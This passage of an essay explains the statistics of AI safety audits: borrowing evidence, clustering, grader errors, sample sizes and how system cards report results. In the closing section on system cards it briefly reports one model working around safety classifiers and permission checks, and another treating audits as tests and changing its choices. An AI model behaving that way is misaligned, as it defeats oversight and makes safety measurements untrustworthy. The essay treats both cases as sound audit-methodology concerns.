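An auditor could also weight the evidence from each transcript by how closely its request resembles the one in question. Text embeddings can be used to measure this resemblance because they represent requests with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers. However, requests with similar meanings may have different failure rates.

In *ProEval*, a Google DeepMind study, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared measures of similarity. They tried to estimate how often Gemini 2.5 Flash gave wrong answers on nine benchmarks while grading only 1% of each. Their method starts with a prediction for every question, chooses which questions to grade, and updates its predictions for similar questions. The table averages their published estimation errors over the nine benchmarks.

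| Basis for similarity | Average error, in percentage points | Benchmarks where it beat random sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (random sampling) | 6.7 | |
| Text embeddings | 10.6 | 2 of 9 |
| Text embeddings tuned on earlier results | 7.3 | 4 of 9 |
| Other models' scores on the same questions | 1.5 | 9 of 9 |

Embeddings did better in a variant that used no results from other models, beating random sampling on six benchmarks. But overall, other models' results on a question were a far better guide than its wording. Even an error of 1.5 points would be too large for estimating a failure rate near 1%.

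A likely reason, given in *ProbeLLM* (2026), is that prompt embeddings tend to group prompts by topic, which mixes errors with different causes. *ProbeLLM* addresses this by also embedding the model's answer and the grader's verdict, but it does so for known failures, and a clean audit has none.

The evidence one category can lend another depends on the correlation r between their true failure rates, not on how similar their text is. With a text-similarity score of 0.5, the auditor still can't count 1,200 medication transcripts as 600 self-harm ones. In the simple model with a known average, learning the medication rate exactly reduces the uncertainty about the self-harm rate from τ² to τ²(1 − r²). At τ = 1 percentage point and r = 0.5, that raises the evidence lent from 99 transcripts to only 132.

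### Transcripts from an earlier version

An earlier version of the same assistant may be a better neighbour than another category, because the auditor can compare the two versions on the same kind of request. Let δ² be the variance of the change in failure rate from one version to the next. Then n_old transcripts from the previous version are worth

n_old / (1 + n_old × δ²/σ²)

transcripts from the new one. With 1,000 old self-harm transcripts and a failure rate near 1%, that is 284 if δ is half a percentage point and 90 if it is a full point. *Using phase II data for the analysis of phase III studies* (2016) uses the same principle for drug trials. It multiplies the earlier trial's sample size by the variance of the estimate if the trials did not differ, divided by the variance once differences between them are included.

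The auditor can estimate δ from past upgrades. If each version had 1,000 transcripts in the category, sampling error adds about 0.00002 to the average squared change in the failure rate. A typical measured change of 0.67 points is 0.000045 when squared, which leaves about 0.000025 for real changes. The square root of that gives a δ of 0.5 points. A few upgrades will not determine δ well, for the same reason that a few categories do not determine τ well. One value may also not suit every category. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, OpenAI's rate of hateful replies tripled while its self-harm rate hardly changed.

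Huang and colleagues found that using an unsuitable earlier model could increase the error up to a hundredfold. Gemma-3-27B was a good guide to Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the smaller Gemma-3-12B was a poor one. Their software selects models with similar patterns of errors and gives no estimate if it finds fewer than three in the target's group.

Medical regulators already accept this kind of borrowing. In 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, after an analysis that combined its final trial with an earlier one. The FDA's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), cites this case. According to *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FDA asks companies in the draft to find all the relevant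 earlier data, including unfavourable studies, and to report the prior's influence as an effective sample size. *FDA’s Bayesian Guidance*, by the trial consultancy Cytel, adds that companies should decide how to discount earlier trials before seeing their results. An auditor who already knows that the old version did well is poorly placed to decide how much those results should count.

The discount can be fixed in advance, or it can depend on the new data, so that old results count for less when the new ones differ from them. The second option requires enough new data to reveal a difference. If the new version fails 3% of self-harm requests, a sample of 60 transcripts will still contain no failures 16% of the time and appear consistent with a good earlier record.

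### The exceptional category

The main objection to borrowing is that it hides a category with an unusually high failure rate, which is what an audit is meant to find. Suppose the assistant fails 5% of self-harm requests and about 1% of everything else, and the auditor finds three failures in the 60 transcripts. The category's own data give the correct rate of 5%. Partial pooling reduces the estimate to 2.5% if τ is one percentage point, and to 1.5% if τ is half a point. Studies that favour pooling usually measure average accuracy over all groups, which can improve even as the estimate for the worst group gets worse.

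Pooling protects against false alarms, which are a serious weakness of separate estimates. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) lists the tendency to over-interpret extreme results among the problems of analysing trial subgroups. If an audit had 30 categories with 60 transcripts each, and the assistant failed exactly 1% of requests in every category, at least one category would show a failure rate of 5% or more by chance about half the time.

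Defenders of borrowing also have ways to make it less likely to hide a real exception:

- The auditor can test the method on large categories by hiding all but 60 transcripts, estimating the rate with borrowing, and comparing it with the rate in the hidden ones. The worst result matters more here than the average.
- A model with heavier tails than a bell curve allows for a few very unusual categories. In the formula above, every category moves the same fraction of the way to the average if they have equal samples. With heavier tails, a category whose data put it far from the others moves less.
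- A wider prior for τ lends fewer transcripts.
- Some models borrow only within groups of categories that gave similar results, or borrow less when results vary widely. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) describes both kinds.

These are good answers when the exceptional category has produced some failures. They help much less when its few transcripts contain no failures, because nothing in the data then distinguishes it from the others. Borrowing evidence from similar categories is therefore reasonable for estimating rates and deciding where to test next, but a claim that one category is safe should rest on that category's own evidence.

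### Report own and borrowed evidence separately

For self-harm, the auditor should report 60 transcripts from that category and, in a separate column, 99 borrowed from similar categories, with a note that the 99 assumes a τ of one percentage point. A single total of 159 would hide that most of the evidence comes from other categories. If the auditor has no basis for choosing τ, the second column should stay blank.

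A borrowed count calls for caution if it is larger than the category's own count, and it is a mistake if it exceeds the combined effective sample size of all the lending categories. It is also a bad sign if the borrowed count changes greatly when the auditor leaves out one lending category or doubles τ, or if the category's own failure rate lies outside the pooled interval. An estimated τ of zero usually means that the audit was too small to detect differences between categories. Herlihy and colleagues detected no variation between groups in how often their system missed patients who needed care, but warned that the samples were too small to show that the groups were equal.

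## Turn the evidence into an upper bound, allowing for grading errors

When an audit finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but it assumes that the transcripts are independent, and the 1,200 medication transcripts are not. At an intra-cluster correlation of 0.2, they give the same precision as 429 independent transcripts. Statisticians disagree about whether it is legitimate to use 429 in the formula instead of 1,200.

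### Can an effective sample size go into a binomial formula?

Kaur argues that an effective sample size cannot be used as n in the Clopper–Pearson interval, the exact interval for a failure rate. That interval comes from the probability of k failures in n independent trials, where n is a whole number, and an effective sample size is usually a fraction. An effective sample size also comes from a variance formula, which describes how much an estimate would vary, not how likely a result with no failures is. Kaur's reporting template therefore includes both the exact bound computed from the nominal counts and a bound from a method that models how the transcripts depend on one another.

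Survey statisticians make the substitution routinely. Graubard and Korn (1998), in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, proposed it for conditions that few respondents have, such as HIV. In their limited simulations, it was more reliable than three alternatives. Ward (2019), in *kg_nchs*, sets out the calculation of what is now known as the Korn–Graubard interval:

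1. Divide p(1 − p) by the estimated variance of the rate p. This gives the effective sample size, n*.
2. Reduce n* a little if there are few clusters, much as Anglin recommends.
3. Use n* as the number of trials and n* × p as the number of failures in the exact formula, even if they are fractions.

The earlier version of the assistant failed 24 of the 1,200 medication tests. Its n* is about 420, which step 2 reduces to 412, and the same failure rate gives 8.2 failures in 412 tests. The one-sided upper bound is therefore 3.55%, compared with 2.8% if the transcripts were independent.

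*National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) made this interval the standard for the main US health statistics agency. But the standard doesn't help when an audit finds no failures, because n* is then 0/0. In that case, the agency uses the nominal sample size and flags the estimate for a statistician to review. In one of Ward's examples, none of 376 doctors' visits by Hispanic men aged 18 to 44 involved heart failure, so the effective sample size is 376. The same rule would give the medication category an effective sample size of 1,200 transcripts and a bound of 0.25%, ignoring the clustering.

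Simulations of the method also leave out clean audits. *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys* (Franco, Little and colleagues, 2018) tested 648 combinations of settings with 10,000 samples each, but excluded every sample whose estimated variance was zero. In clustered samples, all the intervals tested contained the true rate too rarely when the design effect was a simple estimate from the sample. The main cause was error in the effective sample size, and estimating it better helped more than the reduction in step 2. This suggests that the substitution is tolerable when the effective sample size is well known, but a clean audit provides no estimate of it.

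Public health has a similar split in *lot quality assurance* surveys, which use small samples to classify an area as acceptable or not. *Choosing a Cluster Sampling Design for Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Surveys* describes two ways to plan these surveys. One inflates the binomial variance by a design effect, and the other models each cluster with the beta-binomial distribution, which is also one of Kaur's two suggestions. Kaur's other suggestion, generalized estimating equations, normally estimates the variance from the observed outcomes, so it gives a margin of zero when there are no failures.

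### Three bounds for the medication category

Using the design effect, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/429), or 0.70%.

The beta-binomial model assumes that each scenario has its own failure rate and that these rates follow a beta distribution with mean p. At ρ = 0.2, the probability that all ten transcripts from one scenario are safe is

(1 − p) × (1 − 4p/5) × (1 − 4p/6) × … × (1 − 4p/13).

Each factor is the chance that the next transcript is safe, given that all the previous ones were. The 4 is (1 − ρ)/ρ. The first transcript counts as a full trial, the second as 4/5 of one and the tenth as only 4/13, because nine safe results have already shown that this scenario is probably an easy one. When p is small, the product is close to (1 − p) raised to the power

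4 × (1/4 + 1/5 + … + 1/13) ≈ 5.39.

Ten transcripts from one scenario therefore count as 5.39 independent trials. The 120 scenarios count as 646, and the upper bound is 0.46%.

The most cautious method counts each scenario as a single test.

| Method | Equivalent independent transcripts | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore clustering | 1,200 | 0.25% |
| Beta-binomial model, ρ = 0.2 | 646 | 0.46% |
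| Design effect, ρ = 0.2 | 429 | 0.70% |
| Count scenarios | 120 | 2.5% |

*An effective sample size for predicting plant disease incidence* (1999) calculates the same kind of count for leaves. A plant is healthy only if all its leaves are, just as a scenario is clean only if all its transcripts are. The effective sample size is the number of independent leaves that would give the same chance of a healthy plant as the beta-binomial model. It generally lies between the design-effect figure and the actual number of leaves, as 646 lies between 429 and 1,200.

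### Why the bounds differ

The design effect and the beta-binomial model measure different things, even with the same ρ. The design effect measures how much the estimated failure rate would vary between audits, and one scenario with four failures adds much more to that variance than four scenarios with one failure each. The beta-binomial model gives the chance of a clean result, which an auditor needs to judge how surprising such a result is. That chance depends only on how likely it is that at least one scenario fails, regardless of how many failures the scenario contains.

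The earlier version's 24 failures came from 11 scenarios, an average of 2.2 per failing scenario. Dividing 1,200 by 2.2 gives about 550 independent transcripts and an upper bound of 0.54%. The design effect is higher, about 2.9, because it is roughly an average that weights each failing scenario by its number of failures. That weighted average is never below the plain one, so the design effect gives a cautious bound for a clean audit when failures are rare and the value of ρ is right.

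The effective sample size of 646 depends on the assumed beta distribution as well as on ρ. If a few scenarios fail 20% of the time and the rest never fail, the correlation is still about 0.2, but the 1,200 transcripts count as only 536 and the bound rises to 0.56%, the worst case for that ρ. If a fifth of all failures came from scenarios that always fail and the rest were scattered evenly, the effective sample size would be 984 and the bound 0.30%. At the earlier version's failure rate, the beta-binomial model predicts about 12 failing scenarios, close to the actual 11, but 11 scenarios are too few to confirm the distribution's shape.

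An error in ρ can matter more. At ρ = 0.6, roughly the value for repeated prompts in Broadwater and Broadwater's data, the model gives an effective sample size of 291 transcripts and a bound of 1.0%. An auditor who has no good source for ρ should use the 2.5% bound.

### Work backwards from the bound

The dispute matters less if the auditor calculates the bound first. The auditor chooses a method that suits how the transcripts were collected, finds a valid 95% upper bound U, and then converts it into a count:

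n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − U).

This count of clean independent transcripts is the bound-equivalent sample size. For the beta-binomial bound, it is 646. Because the count only expresses a bound the auditor already has, the auditor doesn't need to put a fractional sample size into a formula meant for whole numbers.

The conversion also works where a ratio of variances gives 0/0 or a misleading answer. In the earlier over-sampling example, an auditor graded 500 transcripts from the risky 5% of traffic and 500 from the other 95%. If all 1,000 were clean, the highest overall failure rate compatible with the result would be about 0.57%, which would occur if every failure were in that 95%. The bound-equivalent sample size would be about 526, although the same design can estimate the overall rate as precisely as 3,900 random transcripts. The six clean agent campaigns have a bound-equivalent sample size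 of six campaigns.

The count is valid only if the bound is, and it does not account for transfer error. If the auditor assumes that the assistant fails at most twice as often on real questions as on the audit questions, the bound doubles to 0.93% and the count falls to about 322.

When an audit finds failures, the auditor must also decide how to express the bound as a number of transcripts. The earlier version's bound of 3.55% is what 83 clean transcripts would give. Reporting 83 correctly describes what the auditor can claim, but it makes a large audit of a poor system look like a small audit. If the observed failure rate is instead kept at 2%, 412 independent transcripts would give the same bound. The auditor should report 412 as the amount of evidence, along with the number of failures and the bound.

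### Graders that miss failures

A clean audit means that the grader noticed no failures, but so far we have assumed that there were none to notice. A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of true failures that it flags. If the medication grader has a sensitivity of 80%, flagged failures are 80% as common as real ones, so the 646 transcripts provide as much evidence as about 517 perfectly graded ones, and the bound rises to 0.58%.

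Sensitivity can be much lower than that. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a model that graded AI agents handling transactions in a live product. The grader found only about a fifth of the kinds of defect that people found. In the main batch it flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. A report of no failures therefore gives no bound unless the grader's sensitivity is known. If a grader flagged only a fifth of medication failures, the 646 transcripts would count as 129, and the bound would be 2.3%.

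The auditor can measure sensitivity by giving the grader transcripts that people have already identified as failures. Suppose it catches 40 out of 50. The estimated sensitivity is 80%, but the true value could be lower. To keep 95% confidence overall, the auditor can split the 5% risk of error equally between the two unknowns, using a 97.5% lower bound on the sensitivity (66.3%) and a 97.5% upper bound on the rate of flagged failures (0.57%). Dividing the second by the first gives an upper bound of 0.86% on the failure rate. This is equivalent to about 347 clean transcripts, a number reduced more by uncertainty about the grader's sensitivity than by its estimated 20% miss rate.

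### Graders that raise false alarms

When failures are rare, even an accurate grader can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, and the grader catches 80% of failures but also flags 0.1% of safe transcripts. In 100,000 transcripts, it would flag 80 real failures and about 100 safe transcripts, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. Even if the assistant were perfectly safe, the grader would have only about a 30% chance of flagging nothing in 1,200 transcripts.

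Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. It also uses the grader's *specificity*, the share of safe transcripts that it passes. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows, flags come from two sources:

flag rate = sensitivity × failure rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − failure rate).

Solving for the failure rate gives

failure rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

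In the example, the flag rate is 0.18%, and the correction gives (0.0018 + 0.999 − 1)/0.799, or 0.1%. But this works only because the specificity is known almost exactly. If it were 99.82% instead of 99.9%, the same flag rate would imply no failures. To show that a grader's false alarm rate is below 0.1%, people would have to confirm that about 3,000 transcripts are safe, and the grader would have to pass all of them.

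Published audits have run into this problem. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier with a specificity of 96.8% and set the corrected rate to zero whenever the classifier flagged less than 3.2%. That rule is reasonable for the common outcomes the paper studied, but in a safety audit it would turn nearly every low failure rate into zero.

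The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is small when the grader is weak, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found that errors grow roughly in proportion to its reciprocal. With a denominator of 0.44, the correction gave intervals about nine times as wide as those from a method that calibrates the grader's numerical scores. But the correction stayed almost unbiased when the human-checked set had a different mix of outcomes from the test. This matters for audits because auditors usually have to collect known failures deliberately.

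When failures are rare, the simplest way to handle grading errors is to have people read every flagged transcript. The 100,000 transcripts above contain only about 180 flags, and removing the false flags leaves the grader's sensitivity as the main unknown. The reviewers should not see the grader's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdict, which biased the human labels towards it.

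### How low a rate a human-checked sample can support

Prediction-powered inference combines many machine verdicts with a smaller random sample that people have also checked:

failure rate = flag rate in all transcripts + (human failure rate − flag rate) in the checked sample.

The machine verdicts supply most of the precision, and the checked sample corrects their bias. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also describes a refinement, PPI++, that adjusts the weight given to the machine verdicts.

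A small checked sample cannot support a claim of a very low failure rate, though the method is attractive when failures are common. Suppose a grader flags 0.1% of 100,000 transcripts, and people check 500 random ones and always agree with it. The estimate is 0.1%, with a textbook margin of about 0.02 percentage points. But 500 checks without a missed failure are compatible with missed failures in up to 0.6% of all transcripts. The true failure rate could therefore be several times the estimate, and grading another million transcripts by machine would not change that. To show that the grader misses failures in less than 0.1% of transcripts, people would have to check about 3,000 random ones and find no missed failures.

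Measuring sensitivity on known failures can take less work, because the auditor doesn't have to wait for rare failures to appear at random. But it also assumes that the grader is as good at spotting the current assistant's failures as the known ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* explains that error rates for the Rogan–Gladen correction can carry over from one model to another if the grader behaves the same way on both. PPI++ needs human labels for the model under test. A new assistant might fail more subtly than the old one, and the sensitivity measured on the old one's failures would then be too high.

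More human-checked labels narrow the range of a corrected estimate, but the estimate still depends on the grading error rates being the same in the checked set and the set being corrected. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied error rates from 288 human-checked cases to a different set of 300. The corrected difference between two versions of a system ranged from −0.15 to +0.20, too wide to show which was better.

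Several recent methods account for uncertainty about the grader in their final result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the Rogan–Gladen estimate and a way to allocate human labels that shortens it. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests whether a failure rate exceeds a limit, and adjusts the pass mark to allow for the small size of the human-checked set. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds bounds on how bad the grader could be, which help only if someone can justify them.

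### When corrections can be multiplied

Multiplying 646 by 0.8 gives 517, which is correct if the grader misses whole scenarios at a time and the scenarios it misses are typical. If it misses each failure independently, 517 is too cautious and the count should be about 566, because a scenario with several failures gives the grader several chances to detect one. If the grader mainly detects failures that occur repeatedly in a scenario, 517 is too high.

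Multiplying the corrections for clustering and unequal weights is approximately right if the weights are unrelated to both the outcomes and the clusters. Over-sampling risky requests breaks that condition by design. Transfer error caps the amount of evidence rather than reducing it by a fixed factor, so the auditor has to account for it after the other corrections.

Where the conditions fail, the auditor can include all the sources of error in a single simulation. In each of 10,000 simulation rounds, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resampled 82 scientific papers with replacement, drew new values for the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, and applied the Rogan–Gladen formula. The spread of the results reflects both the clustering and the classifier's errors. Like other bootstraps, this method does not work for a clean result, which still needs a direct bound.

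### What a clean result shows about very rare failures

An upper bound of 0.58% leaves open whether the assistant fails once in 1,000 requests or once in 100,000. To measure how well a clean result separates two such rates, Kaur uses the same calculation as for a failed attack campaign. For n independent transcripts, the odds in favour of the lower rate grow by a factor of

[(1 − lower rate) / (1 − higher rate)]^n.

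The table shows this factor for 520 clean prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark. The medication category's 517 would give nearly identical results.

| Failure rates compared | Factor from 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed for a factor of ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% and 0.5% | 14 | 458 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 1.003 | 460,514 |

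The clean result is strong evidence at a failure rate of 1% but weak evidence at 0.01%. At 0.01%, someone who thought the two rates being compared were equally likely before the audit would afterwards give the lower one a probability of about 51%. With the same clustering and grader as in the medication category, evidence favoring the lower rate by a factor of ten at that level would require about 10,700 scenarios with ten transcripts each.

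When the rates being compared are very low, a failure is far more informative than a clean result. One failure in 520 prompts nearly doubles the odds that the rate is 0.01% rather than 0.005%. But when the rates are 1% and 0.5%, one failure favours the lower rate by a factor of about seven, because a 1% rate would produce about five failures on average.

These factors look small partly because Kaur compares rates that differ only twofold. The same 520 clean prompts favour a rate of 0.01% over 1% by a factor of about 177. A clean audit can therefore be good evidence that a serious problem is absent, even if it provides almost no evidence about whether a rare problem has become half as common.

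A large enough test is impractical for the rarest failures. Kaur considers two possible failure rates, one half the other, and a test limited to 100,000 independent prompts. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, Kaur calculates that a clean result cannot double the odds in favour of the lower one. For such categories, Kaur recommends that developers state that clean results cannot establish safety at any feasible scale, and name the other evidence they rely on.

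## Plan, report and check the evidence for each category

Before collecting any transcripts, the auditor can calculate how many a category needs, unless the category's failures are too rare for testing to measure. For example, ruling out a failure rate of 0.5% with 95% confidence takes 598 independent transcripts with no failures, because 598 is the smallest n for which 0.995^n is at most 0.05.

The amount of work needed to collect 598 transcripts from a category depends on how the auditor finds them. If the category makes up 0.5% of traffic, a random sample of all traffic needs about 120,000 transcripts to contain 598 from the category on average, and about 128,000 to have a 95% chance of containing at least 598. An auditor who can sort requests first and sample the category directly has to grade only 598, but the result covers only requests that the sorter assigns to the category.

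### Sample sizes for a single category

A plan that allows no failures often rejects a good system. The table shows how often an assistant that fails 0.1% of the time, a fifth of the limit, would pass each of three plans that rule out a 0.5% failure rate.

| Failures allowed | Transcripts needed | Chance that the assistant passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 598 | 55% |
| 1 | 947 | 76% |
| 2 | 1,258 | 87% |

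The auditor has to choose a row before seeing any results. These counts assume independent transcripts and perfect grading. In the invented audit, the 120 medication scenarios are equivalent to about 517 such transcripts, so reaching 598 would take about 139 scenarios. For agents, ruling out a 5% chance that another campaign succeeds would take 59 campaigns with no successes, instead of six.

How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Under Kaur's rule, if releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the model is unsafe are O before the test, the test must shift those odds towards safety by a factor of at least L × O. With even odds and L = 100, a test of 915 independent prompts with no failures is enough to favour a failure rate of 0.5% over 1%. Favouring 0.005% over 0.01% by the same factor takes 92,097 prompts. Both L and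 O are judgments, but the developer must state them to use the rule.

Comparing two versions takes far more data than checking one. Ruling out a 1% failure rate requires 299 prompts with no failures. Kaur calculates that an auditor needs about 3,679 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that the new version has halved that rate.

### Many categories and many versions

If an audit has 20 categories, each with a 95% confidence upper bound, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one bound is too low can be as high as 64%. For all 20 bounds to hold at once with 95% confidence, the auditor can allow each one a 0.25% risk of error. Because 0.05/20 equals 0.05², this doubles the sample, apart from rounding, to 1,196 clean transcripts per category. The requirement rises slowly after that, to 1,517 per category for 100 categories.

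A developer needs no correction if it will claim that every category is below 0.5% when all 20 pass, and will claim nothing otherwise. For the claim to be false, at least one category must be at or above the limit, and that category has at most a 5% chance of passing. The correction is necessary when the developer publishes whichever categories passed, or publishes 20 separate bounds that readers will use together. But an all-or-nothing claim is hard to achieve with plans that allow no failures. An assistant that failed 0.05% of the time in every category would produce 20 clean samples of 598 only about once in 400 audits.

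The same problem arises over time, as each new version gets its own audit. deVadoss simulated 5,000 sequences of 24 audits, with 400 transcripts per audit. Each version had a 70% chance of being acceptable, with a failure rate of 2%. Otherwise, its failure rate was exactly 5%, which was the limit.

| Permitted risk of error | Acceptable versions that passed | Sequences with at least one wrong pass |
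| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% in every audit | 94% | 23% |
| Halved after each audit | 21% | 1% |
| α-investing | 92% | 34% |

Halving protects best against wrong passes, but its later audits require more evidence than 400 transcripts can provide. Under α-investing, the auditor uses up some of the permitted risk on each audit and regains some when a version passes. In this simulation, it did slightly worse on both measures than using 5% every time. Unlike the 5% rule, though, α-investing guarantees, roughly speaking, a limit on the expected share of passes that are wrong, even if most versions are unacceptable.

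### A bad category inside a good average

deVadoss also simulated an audit that hides a weak group. The limit is again 5%, and an audit of 400 transcripts passes if it contains no more than 11 failures. The assistant fails 15% of requests from one group and 2% of everything else.

| Group's share of traffic | Chance that 400 transcripts pass | Chance that 1,600 pass | Random transcripts needed to check the group |
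| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 85% | 100% | 31,200 |
| 5% | 63% | 99.8% | 6,240 |
| 10% | 33% | 91% | 3,120 |
| 20% | 4% | 9% | 1,560 |

A larger audit is more likely to pass this assistant because the overall failure rate is below 5% in every row, and more transcripts measure that rate more precisely. When the group makes up 1% of requests, the overall rate is 2.13%, and only about four of the 400 transcripts come from the group.

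The last column is based on a separate audit of the group. An auditor who can sample the group directly needs 312 transcripts for an 80% chance of passing it if it fails 2% of the time. If the group makes up 1% of traffic, a random sample of all traffic must contain about 31,200 transcripts to include that many from the group.

deVadoss concludes that an overall audit is not weak evidence about a small group but no evidence at all. That is close to the truth for four transcripts, but it goes too far for larger groups. Forty clean transcripts from a 10% group cannot meet the 5% limit, yet they do rule out failure rates above 8.8% at the confidence level deVadoss uses.

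The list of groups must also be fixed in advance, because a developer who defines the groups after seeing the failures can spread those failures across several groups so that each group passes.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose an auditor can grade 12,000 transcripts across 20 categories, the largest with 30% of the traffic and the smallest with 0.5%. If all the transcripts are independent and clean, how the auditor divides them among the categories determines the upper bound on each category's failure rate.

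| Rule | Largest category | Smallest category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion to traffic | 3,600 transcripts, 0.08% | 60 transcripts, 4.9% |
| Equal numbers | 600 transcripts, 0.50% | 600 transcripts, 0.50% |
| Half the budget by each rule | 2,100 transcripts, 0.14% | 330 transcripts, 0.90% |

Equal numbers of transcripts suit an audit that makes the same claim about every category. SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, has a version with 300 questions in each of seven categories. A perfect score on all 2,100 independent questions would put the overall error rate below 0.14%, but would only put the error rate in each category below 1.0%. Categories with lower acceptable failure rates should have more transcripts. A category with a limit of 0.1% needs 2,995 clean transcripts, ten times as many as a category with a limit of 1%.

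Checking equal numbers from each category is a poor way to estimate the overall rate. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice test on which its true accuracy was 80.54%. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence, which produced a few large groups and several small ones, then repeatedly drew 200 answers to check. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points when they drew equal numbers from each group and 2.46 when they drew in proportion to group size. Getting the same precision with equal numbers would take about 3.4 times as many checks.

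Neyman allocation samples more from groups that are large or have variable outcomes. Even when tested with the true variances, which a real auditor would not know, it lowered the error only to 2.41 points. It is also risky for safety audits because a category with no failures in a pilot test has an estimated variance of zero and would therefore get no transcripts.

People with limited time must also choose between grading transcripts themselves and measuring the errors of a grading model. Choi and colleagues compared the two approaches for 56 pairings of a model with a grader, and measuring the grader's errors needed fewer human labels in only six. When Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5's answers, it was right 84% of the time, yet measuring the grader's errors would have taken four times as many labels as checking the answers directly.

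This result depends on wrong answers being common. When failures are rare and people read every flagged transcript, the only thing left to estimate is the share of failures the grading model misses. Suppose it catches 80% of failures. Testing it on 50 known failures would estimate that rate with a relative error of about 7%. Estimating a 0.1% failure rate equally precisely by human grading alone would take about 200,000 transcripts. However, the known failures have to resemble the new ones, and the grading model still has to process a very large sample.

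### What system cards give the reader

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, specifies which of the two each evaluation covers. It gives margins of error for many of its category rates. But its summary reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or permission checks in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions" without giving the number of completions. Ten cases in 200,000 completions and 1,000 cases in 20 million would both fit that description, but the larger sample would give a margin of error about one-tenth as wide.

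Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 compared the model with Opus 5 by topic. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. The summary mentions a margin of error only for a slightly lower result on election integrity. Readers need a margin of error for every comparison, because testing 20 categories with no real change at the 95% confidence level would still produce one false positive on average.

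OpenAI describes how it selects its test requests. In the July 2026 card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it adopted deliberately difficult test conversations because its older tests had become too easy to show progress. For GPT-6 Astra, it reports results on challenging requests from both production and people trying to provoke failures. In an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, it says it measures safety at the lowest reasoning settings, which cover the vast majority of use. These descriptions help a reader judge which way a rate might be biased, but converting it into a rate for ordinary traffic would also require each request's chance of selection.

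Test awareness also complicates the count. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models. In 43% of transcripts from an automated behaviour audit, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity suggested that it had treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. cheema objects that the card's wording leaves the true share unclear and that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the count for test awareness. If the assistant in the invented audit recognised 43% of the medication scenarios as tests and never failed those, only the other 57% could have revealed a failure, and the count would fall from 517 to about 295.

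### What to print for each category

Kaur's reporting template has 22 entries for each category. They include the trial unit, the exact numbers of tests and failures, the number of responses per prompt, the intra-cluster correlation and two upper bounds, one of which allows for clustering. The developer must also state the strongest claim the test supports. Most entries require no new measurements, but developers do have to measure the success rates of attacks against known safe and unsafe models. The template omits the grader's error rates, the sampling weights and any evidence borrowed from other categories, all of which can change a count substantially.

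Few readers will study 22 entries for each of 20 categories. Pollsters handle this with a short table that lists each subgroup, such as women or people under 30, with its number of interviews and margin of error. An audit can use a similar table for its categories and put the remaining entries in an appendix.

Statistical agencies go further and withhold weak estimates so that readers don't read too much into them. The US National Center for Health Statistics suppresses a percentage if its nominal or effective sample size is below 30, or if its confidence interval is at least 30 percentage points wide. A minimum of 30 is too low for most safety claims, because 30 clean transcripts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%. An auditor should also keep the row for a category with little evidence, because a missing category looks like one that nobody needs to worry about. The row should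 show the upper bound, however high it is, and leave out only figures that the data cannot support.

Each table also needs a version and an end date. In deVadoss's scheme, a claim applies to one fixed combination of model, instructions and tools, and lapses when any of these changes or the stated period ends. Later corrections should be visible, for example in a change log like the one in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

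### The finished table for the invented audit

The medication and self-harm rows assume a grader that catches 80% of failures. The agent example needs no grading correction because software checked whether each attack had succeeded.

| Category | Transcripts graded | Trial unit | Bound-equivalent sample size | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Population described | Borrowed evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
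| Medication questions | 1,200 | Transcript, ten per scenario | About 517 | 0.58% | Questions like the written scenarios only | None |
| Self-harm | 60 | Transcript, one per user | About 48 | 6.1% | Real requests that the sorter recognises | 99 transcripts, if similar categories' failure rates have a standard deviation of one percentage point |
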